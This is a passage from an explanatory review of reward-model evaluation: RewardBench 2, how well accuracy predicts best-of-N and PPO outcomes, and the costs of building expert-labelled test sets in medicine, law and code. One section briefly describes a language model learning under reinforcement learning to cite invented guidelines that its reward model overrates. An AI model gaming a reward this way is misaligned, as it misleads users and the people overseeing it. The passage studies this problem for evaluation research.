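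| Safety | 450 | Mostly harmful compliance, some of it forced | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered question | The method of construction, with no check of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with many right ones | Manual check |

The factuality labels are the least reliable because people didn't check most of them. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of the items because the two language models disagreed on them, but any mistakes the models shared would remain. Wrong responses with natural errors were harder for reward models than those with errors made on instruction. The researchers still used both kinds because natural errors alone gave too few items.

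When a prompt gives precise instructions, the same language model writes all four responses. If different models wrote them, an otherwise poor response that followed the instructions could be compared with an excellent one that broke them, and the label would depend on whether following instructions or overall quality mattered more.

The ties subset has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The spread matters because training with a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" could make a language model stop saying "green".

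### Good at selecting, poor at training

Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests that included mathematics, code and general knowledge, and each reward model picked one. The average accuracy of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The factuality subset was the best single predictor.

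Two choices probably strengthened the link between test scores and results in use. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that there was little to select between. They also used reward models that varied widely in quality, which raises correlations.

They then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Unlike DPO, PPO scores new responses throughout training. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

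| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

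The three reward models built from Llama had the highest test scores and were the best at selection, but PPO with them barely improved the language model. One reward model built from Tulu scored 23 points lower than the best of them on RewardBench 2, but PPO with it produced a much better language model.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share its lineage with the language model it trains. The mismatch they tested was smaller than "a different model family" suggests, because Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in later training. All 17 reward models also used the same tokenizer, so the experiment did not include more distant families. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B was the third-best reward model for training Llama, despite coming from a different family. That experiment used DPO, so the problem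 may be specific to PPO or to these three reward models.

The practical advice is to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Malik and colleagues also report the 17 models' scores on other tests, which allows a rough comparison of label sources. The correlations below are calculated from those scores, excluding the three reward models trained on reversed labels.

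| Test | Main source of labels | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE preference | People's votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE correctness | Answer keys and programs | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mixed | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | Mixed | 0.43 | −0.81 |

No source of labels usefully predicted PPO results. The negative correlations come mostly from the five mismatched reward models. The nine matched ones produced language models within 1.2 points of one another, so there was almost no difference to predict. Including the three deliberately bad models changes the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results from −0.72 to +0.72. RewardBench 2 could therefore identify very bad reward models but not the best of the decent ones. Both parts of PPE predicted selection results well, though the correctness part had an advantage because it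 shares two sources of questions with the selection experiment.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different outcomes

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the problem in a simulation. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, with different shares of the training labels reversed. Each one in turn played the part of the truth, and the other nine were imperfect substitutes for it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each substitute delivered:

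share of improvement = (true score after using the substitute − starting score) / (true score after using the truth − starting score).

A reward model's result in use can be measured as the share of the possible gain in score that it achieves. If optimising for the truth would raise the score by 10 points and optimising for the reward model raises it by 6, the share is 60%. Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy often had quite different shares.

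Some loss is unavoidable, because the response with the highest score is often one that the reward model has overrated. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves. If a is the reward model's accuracy on random pairs, the share of any gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is

d = sin²(π(a − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths is. If all errors were like this, we could predict the outcome from accuracy alone.

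Real errors can be concentrated in one kind of response. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to answers that cite an invented guideline, and 1% of a language model's answers do so. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. But about 15% of sets of 16 answers contain one, and best-of-16 sampling will select it every time. In reinforcement learning, the language model can learn to cite invented guidelines in nearly every answer. A reward model that lost the same 2 points through scattered mistakes could do far less harm.

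In the simulation, accuracy predicted selection best when the subjects matched. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with the results of selecting mathematics answers, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code pairs. With PPO, mathematics accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with the mathematics result, possibly because training on one subject affects the others.

The best pairs for a test also depended on which use it was meant to predict. Pairs of middling and poor responses were the most predictive for best-of-N, while pairs of good and middling responses were the most predictive for PPO, since PPO training moves the language model towards answers that also score highly against the ground truth.

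*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy can mislead when the test's prompts and responses differ from those in training. Wen, Lou and colleagues found partial support for this, as test scores predicted PPO results less well when the prompts changed. But taking the responses from the language model being trained did not consistently improve the predictions. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations between test scores and results by only 0.02 to 0.03. When the total number of comparisons was fixed, the extra responses had no significant advantage for PPO.

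The simulation used another reward model as the ground truth, so it cannot tell us whether doctors' labels would predict results in use better than answer keys would. It does show that a test with perfect labels can still predict those results only weakly.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a language model improves in reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 gave similar results. A reward model again stood in for ground truth, but results were similar when a GPT model judged the outputs.

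According to one explanation, test scores can fail to predict results in use even when the language model does not exploit the reward model's faults. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model starts out writing the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With accurate rewards, training first makes the mediocre answer more common and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay, but the same mistake would lower its accuracy on a test pair.

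Shang and colleagues also devised a measure that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. If every wrong response scores below the language model's current average, training will usually make those responses less likely, whatever their order. This measure usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three tests, including RewardBench 2, but the language model Qwen3-8B improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasons helps predict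 training results. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as Qwen3-8B, which could explain part of the difference in training results.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found the same difference between uses. Three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but when two of them were used for PPO training, the language models quickly got worse.

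The best counter-evidence comes from a test matched to its purpose. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a general multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the study's own cultural awareness test explained more than 60%. Ma and colleagues make a similar claim for their personalised test, but their rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Those values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, and with so few models a correlation below about 0.89 could be due to chance.

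### What each use requires in medicine and law

These experiments used chat votes, general tests or another reward model as the standard, and none measured a medical or legal outcome. It is therefore uncertain whether accuracy on pairs labelled by physicians or lawyers predicts which reward model will train a better medical or legal assistant. The cultural study gives some reason to hope that a specialist test would predict this better than a general one.

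A developer can check a reward model's competence without a training run by measuring its accuracy on pairs of answers from the same field. The pairs need confirmed labels, naturally occurring errors and no superficial cues that reveal the better answer. A reward model that ranks 95% of realistic dosage pairs correctly can spot wrong doses in that kind of answer. The developer has to test it again if language models later write differently.

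For best-of-N, the developer can test the reward model's picks directly. Suppose a language model answers each of a set of drug questions 16 times. Half of its answers are right, and 90% of the questions get at least one right answer. If the reward model picks a right answer for 70% of the questions, it delivers half of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Where there is no answer key, physicians can compare each pick with a randomly drawn answer without knowing which is which.

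Choosing a reward model for training requires a trial with the developer's own language model, prompts and training method. Test scores can rule out very poor candidates before the trial. The trial's results have to be judged by something other than the reward model, whose own scores will nearly always rise during training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), quality as judged by people often improves at first and then declines as training continues. Experts should therefore compare outputs from several stages of the trial with those of the model before training.

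## What each source costs, and how to combine them

Expert time is usually the largest expense in a specialist test set. A builder can avoid most of that expense by using experts only for pairs that can't be labeled with a program, an answer key or a planted error. Builders can compare designs by their cost per usable pair.

### Cost per usable pair

The cost of a usable pair is roughly

cost = (g + L × (m / 60) × w) / k,

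where g is the cost of generating and screening a candidate pair, L is the number of labels it gets, m is the minutes per label, w is the hourly rate and k is the share of candidates the builder keeps. Suppose generation costs $0.50, two experts each spend 10 minutes at $120 an hour, and the builder keeps 80% of the pairs. Each usable pair then costs $40.50 / 0.8, or about $51.

This version assumes that experts read every candidate. If a program screens the candidates first and passes a share s of them, the cost becomes

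cost = g / (s × k) + L × (m / 60) × w / k.

If the program passes a quarter of the candidates in the same example, a usable pair costs $52.50. If experts had to read all the candidates to find that quarter, a usable pair would cost $202.50. Cheap checks should therefore come before expensive ones, even if the cheap checks discard most of the candidates.

There are also fixed costs, such as writing guidelines and training raters. A fixed cost of $5,000 adds $10 per pair to a test of 500 pairs and $50 per pair to a test of 100.

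### Reported times, prices and yields

Few dataset papers report enough to fill in the whole formula. Hisada and colleagues come closest. They planned 60 minutes of physician time for each health case they adapted for Japan, with 30 for revision and 15 for each of two reviews. The 80 cases cost about 860,000 yen, or 10,750 yen per physician-hour (about $70 at 150 yen to the dollar). Reviewers saved time by checking the criteria and marking a response in the same sitting.

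Longer professional work takes more time to compare. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare work such as spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes. The researchers value that review at $86, using median US wages, but say experts this experienced would probably cost more. Even so, two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

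Marking by machine costs far less than marking by people. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of long research reports, spent $629 on 2,304 evaluations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about $0.27 each. In a sample that people also marked, each report had about 300 criteria. If a person took one minute per criterion at the GDPval wage of about $47 an hour, marking one report once would cost about $240.

| Work | Source | Expert time | Reported cost |
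|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting and reviewing one health case | Hisada and colleagues | 60 minutes | About 10,750 yen |
| First review of one professional task | Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 minutes | $86 at median wages; actual pay not given |
| Writing one ProfBench task and marking three responses | Wang and colleagues | 10–20 hours | Pay rate not disclosed |
| Marking one research report by machine | *DRBench Pro* | None | $0.27 |

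At the GDPval wage, a ProfBench task would cost $470 to $950, or at least $160 for each of the three pairs it can supply.

The share of prompts that turn out to be usable varies as much between sources as price does. RM-Bench started with 984 code prompts and kept 228, because a prompt was usable only if GPT-4o produced both a correct and an incorrect program for it.

| Material | Candidates | Kept | Yield |
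|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, code | 984 prompts | 228 | 23% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 519 prompts | 129 or 183 (the paper gives both) | 25% or 35% |
| Australian legal pairs, all | 3,600 comparisons | 1,220 | 34% |
| Australian legal pairs, two attempted answers | 3,600 comparisons | 263 | 7% |
| Japanese health cases | 80 cases | 79 | 99% |

Most of the Australian pairs from Franzone and colleagues contrast an answer with a refusal, so a builder who wants to test legal substance should budget using the 7% figure.

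The Japanese yield is high because specialists repaired faulty material instead of discarding it. A language model drafted changes for 300 cases, and specialists reviewed 80 of them. They accepted the model's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Repair takes longer per item, but it makes sense when a good question is hard to replace.

### A second label or a new pair?

With a fixed budget, a builder can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Suppose the budget is $25,000, each candidate pair costs $5 to generate, and each label costs $20. Each expert is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the others, and the reward model's true accuracy is 85%.

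The budget covers 1,000 pairs with one label each. Collecting two labels per pair, and a third when the first two differ, reduces that to about 514 pairs but cuts the label error rate to 2.8%. If the builder somehow knew both plans' error rates and corrected for them, the plans would measure accuracy about equally well, with margins of error of 3.2 and 3.4 points, respectively.

The builder has to estimate the label error rate, which is impossible with only one label per pair. The first plan in the table therefore includes a second label for 200 pairs. The last column gives the number of perfectly labelled pairs that would distinguish two reward models equally well. For n pairs with label error rate e, that number is n(1 − 2e)².

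| Plan | Pairs | Label error rate | Margin on corrected accuracy | Equivalent perfect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, with a second on 200 pairs | 840 | 10% | ±4.6 points | 538 |
| Two labels, with a third if they differ | 514 | 2.8% | ±3.5 points | 458 |

Extra labels are better for estimating one reward model's accuracy, while extra pairs are better for choosing between two models.

Extra labels are more worthwhile for both purposes when questions are expensive. If a clinician has to write each question and a candidate costs $100, the budget buys 208 pairs with one label each, worth 133 perfect pairs, or 174 pairs with two or three labels each, worth 155. If experts err on only 2% of pairs, one label is usually enough. More labels from the same kind of expert do not correct a misconception those experts share, so the builder should spend the money on someone with different training.

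Builders can also save on generating responses. Wang and colleagues sampled more responses for ProfBench tasks with variable scores and fewer for those with stable scores. This cut the average from 16 responses per task to four without making their estimates less reliable.

### Giving the labeller tools

Search engines and code interpreters could make labels more accurate or faster to produce. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested this with language models as the labellers. Its system first selects tools that might help with a response, then checks facts by web search, runs code or verifies calculations. A language model uses the results to choose between the responses. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary language-model judge.

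The table shows results for GPT-4o with two sets of instructions. The simple set asks the model which response is better, and the detailed set also tells it to write its own answer first.

| Material | Simple, without → with tools | Detailed, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, one with planted errors | 63% → 81% | 78% → 80% |
| RewardMATH, one wrong solution per problem | 75% → 93% | 88% → 93% |

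On factual answers, better instructions alone added 15 points, and tools then added only two more. Builders should therefore improve the instructions before paying for searches.

Tools helped most on 310 difficult programming problems, where they raised the detailed judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%. The 38% score is below chance, probably because GPT-4 had written the wrong programs in a style the judges preferred, while the correct ones were existing reference solutions. Running the code gave the judge evidence that did not depend on style.

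Tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on easy code, where the judges already scored above 97%. The detailed judge also did better without tools on 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed. Two of those problems had wrong answer keys, and on these the system with tools consistently chose the responses that were actually correct.

GPT-4o did not improve notably when given the same kinds of tools without the surrounding procedure. These are also older models, and current ones may use tools better.

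A long answer contains many claims, so checking them all takes many searches. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by checking only the facts on which two responses differ. If each response makes 12 claims and they differ on three points, the system checks three points instead of 24 claims. The method suits planted errors especially well, since the two versions differ in one place. It cannot show whether the chosen response is safe, because it does not check for mistakes that appear in both responses.

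Search can also mislead a judge. When Peng and colleagues replaced the model's own knowledge with Google results, the GPT-4o mini version of their judge fell from 68.2% to 60.7% accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. They suspect irrelevant search results caused the fall. The Llama version's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 55.2%. Both changes could be partly due to chance, because the test had 154 pairs. For medication questions, a builder could restrict the search to official product information and a current formulary (a reference book of drugs and doses).

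Human experts did not use the tools in either study. A pharmacist with a formulary open should make fewer dosing errors, but two pharmacists who read the same machine-written summary may both repeat its mistake. It is safer to have each expert record a choice before seeing the tool's findings and then note any change. The builder then has independent first votes and can measure how often the tool changes a label.

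### A worked design: 500 pairs on medication advice

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a reward model can judge answers to patients' questions about medicines. All prices, times and yields in this example are illustrative. Clinical pharmacists and physicians each cost $120 an hour, or $2 a minute.

Before building any pairs, two pharmacists read 100 ordinary responses and count the mistakes, which takes about 10 hours. The counts determine which errors to plant and in what proportions. Written guidelines and training take another 15 hours.

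The builder then sorts the questions by how someone could settle the answer.

| Question | Source of the label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many millilitres of a 120 mg/5 ml syrup give 15 mg/kg to a 16 kg child? | Answer key | The only right answer is 10 ml |
| How do I take methotrexate for arthritis? | Planted error | Changing "once a week" to "once a day" makes a sound answer dangerous |
| My mother takes warfarin and has just started an antibiotic. What should we do? | Experts | The answer depends on the antibiotic, her blood tests and any bleeding |

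The 150 pairs with an answer key come from one language model, which answers each question 16 times. A program then looks for a right and a wrong answer of similar length, and finds such a pair for a quarter of the questions. A pharmacist spends five minutes on each pair, checking the key, the units and the working in the chosen response, and keeps 90% of the pairs.

To make **150 pairs with a planted error**, the builder takes good answers to open questions and changes one thing in each, introducing errors such as a wrong dose, a missed interaction, an omitted warning or false reassurance. A program confirms the edit. A pharmacist then spends eight minutes on each pair, checking that the original passage was correct and that the change could matter to a patient, and keeps 75% of the pairs. Another 30 pairs are controls with harmless edits, such as a change of units, and do not count towards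 accuracy.

**200 pairs with natural errors.** The same language model writes both responses in a pair, but the set includes pairs from several models. Two experts independently choose the better response in each pair, with the responses shown in random order. They can call the responses equal or decline a question outside their field. Pharmacists judge questions about doses and interactions, and physicians judge questions about symptoms and urgency. Each label takes 12 minutes. A third expert reads the quarter of pairs on which the first two disagree. The builder drops the 20% of pairs that have no better response, but keeps disputed pairs along with the experts' votes.

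This part should include some questions with missing information, so that the better response may be one that asks for it. The experts need to know that asking can be the right answer.

Finally, an expert who has not seen the labels judges 100 random pairs from the first two parts, at 12 minutes each. The builder needs these judgments to estimate how often the single reader was wrong.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
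|---|---|---|
| 150 pairs with a key | 150 × ($0.50 / (0.25 × 0.9) + $10 / 0.9) | $2,000 |
| 150 pairs with a planted error | 150 × ($1 + $16) / 0.75 | $3,400 |
| 200 pairs with natural errors | 200 × ($1 + 2.25 × $24) / 0.8 | $13,750 |
| 30 control pairs | 30 × $17 | $510 |
| Recheck of 100 pairs | 100 × $24 | $2,400 |
| Error count, guidelines and training | 25 hours × $120 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $25,060 |

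The pairs cost about $50 each on average. The natural errors account for 40% of the pairs and 55% of the cost, but they most closely match the answers the reward model will judge in use. A score of 80% on those 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. If the developer needs more precision, the natural errors are the part to enlarge.

Shortcut tests need little expert time beyond checking a sample of the paraphrases. The builder should run each test (style alone, length alone, hidden prompt, paraphrased responses) on each of the three parts separately. If correct answers tend to be shorter in the keyed pairs and longer in the natural ones, the two length cues could cancel out in the combined result.

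The release should include:

- both responses in each pair, the model that wrote them and the source of the label;
- every expert's vote and field, including ties and refusals to judge;
- the edition of the formulary behind each key, and the place and type of each planted error;
- the number of candidates dropped at each stage, with reasons;
- minutes worked, pay rates and the estimated label error rate;
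- the results of the shortcut tests, and accuracy for each part as well as overall.

The builder may want to hold some pairs back, since a public test can end up in training data. For this reason, Wang and colleagues planned to release half of ProfBench and keep the other half private.

### Changes for contract law

Few contract questions have an answer key. A program can check the last day for giving notice under a clause, but not whether a warranty covers a particular defect. Planted errors can supply more of the ground truth. For example, a test builder can change "may terminate" to "must terminate" or delete an exception to a cap on liability. A lawyer still has to confirm that the change matters under the governing law, because another clause may make it harmless.

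The experts should be qualified in the relevant jurisdiction, and the release should state that jurisdiction and the date of the law they applied. A written rubric helps them weigh the same issues, but where the law is unsettled, the builder should publish the experts' disagreement instead of forcing a majority answer.

Reading time changes the budget most. If a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs 45 minutes for each comparison, a natural-error pair costs about $423 under the same assumptions, and 200 pairs cost nearly $85,000. Having lawyers rank more responses per contract can lower the cost per pair. If a contract takes 30 minutes to read and each response takes another 7.5, a lawyer can rank four responses in an hour, which gives six pairs. Two lawyers' rankings cost $400, or about $67 per pair, compared with $300 when they compare only two responses. Six pairs from one contract provide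 less information than six from different contracts, so the builder should also account for the number of contracts when calculating margins of error.

### Changes for code

For code, experts should spend their time on the tests rather than the pairs. Suppose a programmer at $100 an hour spends 20 minutes checking that a task's description and tests match, and rejects 30% of tasks, about the share that OpenAI judged broken in SWE-bench Pro. Each remaining task supplies two pairs. To get 500 pairs, the programmer has to check about 357 tasks, at a cost of $11,900.

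If program sampling costs $0.50 per task and a quarter of tasks yield both a passing and a failing program, the builder has to start with about 1,430 tasks, which adds roughly $700 and brings the total to about $25 per pair. The sampling should come first, so the programmer doesn't spend time on tasks that yield no pair. A single programmer will miss some faults, so a second should recheck a sample of the accepted tasks.

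Planted bugs are less necessary here because natural failures are cheap to find. But planted bugs are still useful for faults that ordinary samples rarely contain, such as a particular security weakness. People still have to judge readability. Having three programmers each spend 10 minutes on a pair would cost $50, twice as much as labelling a pair by running the code.
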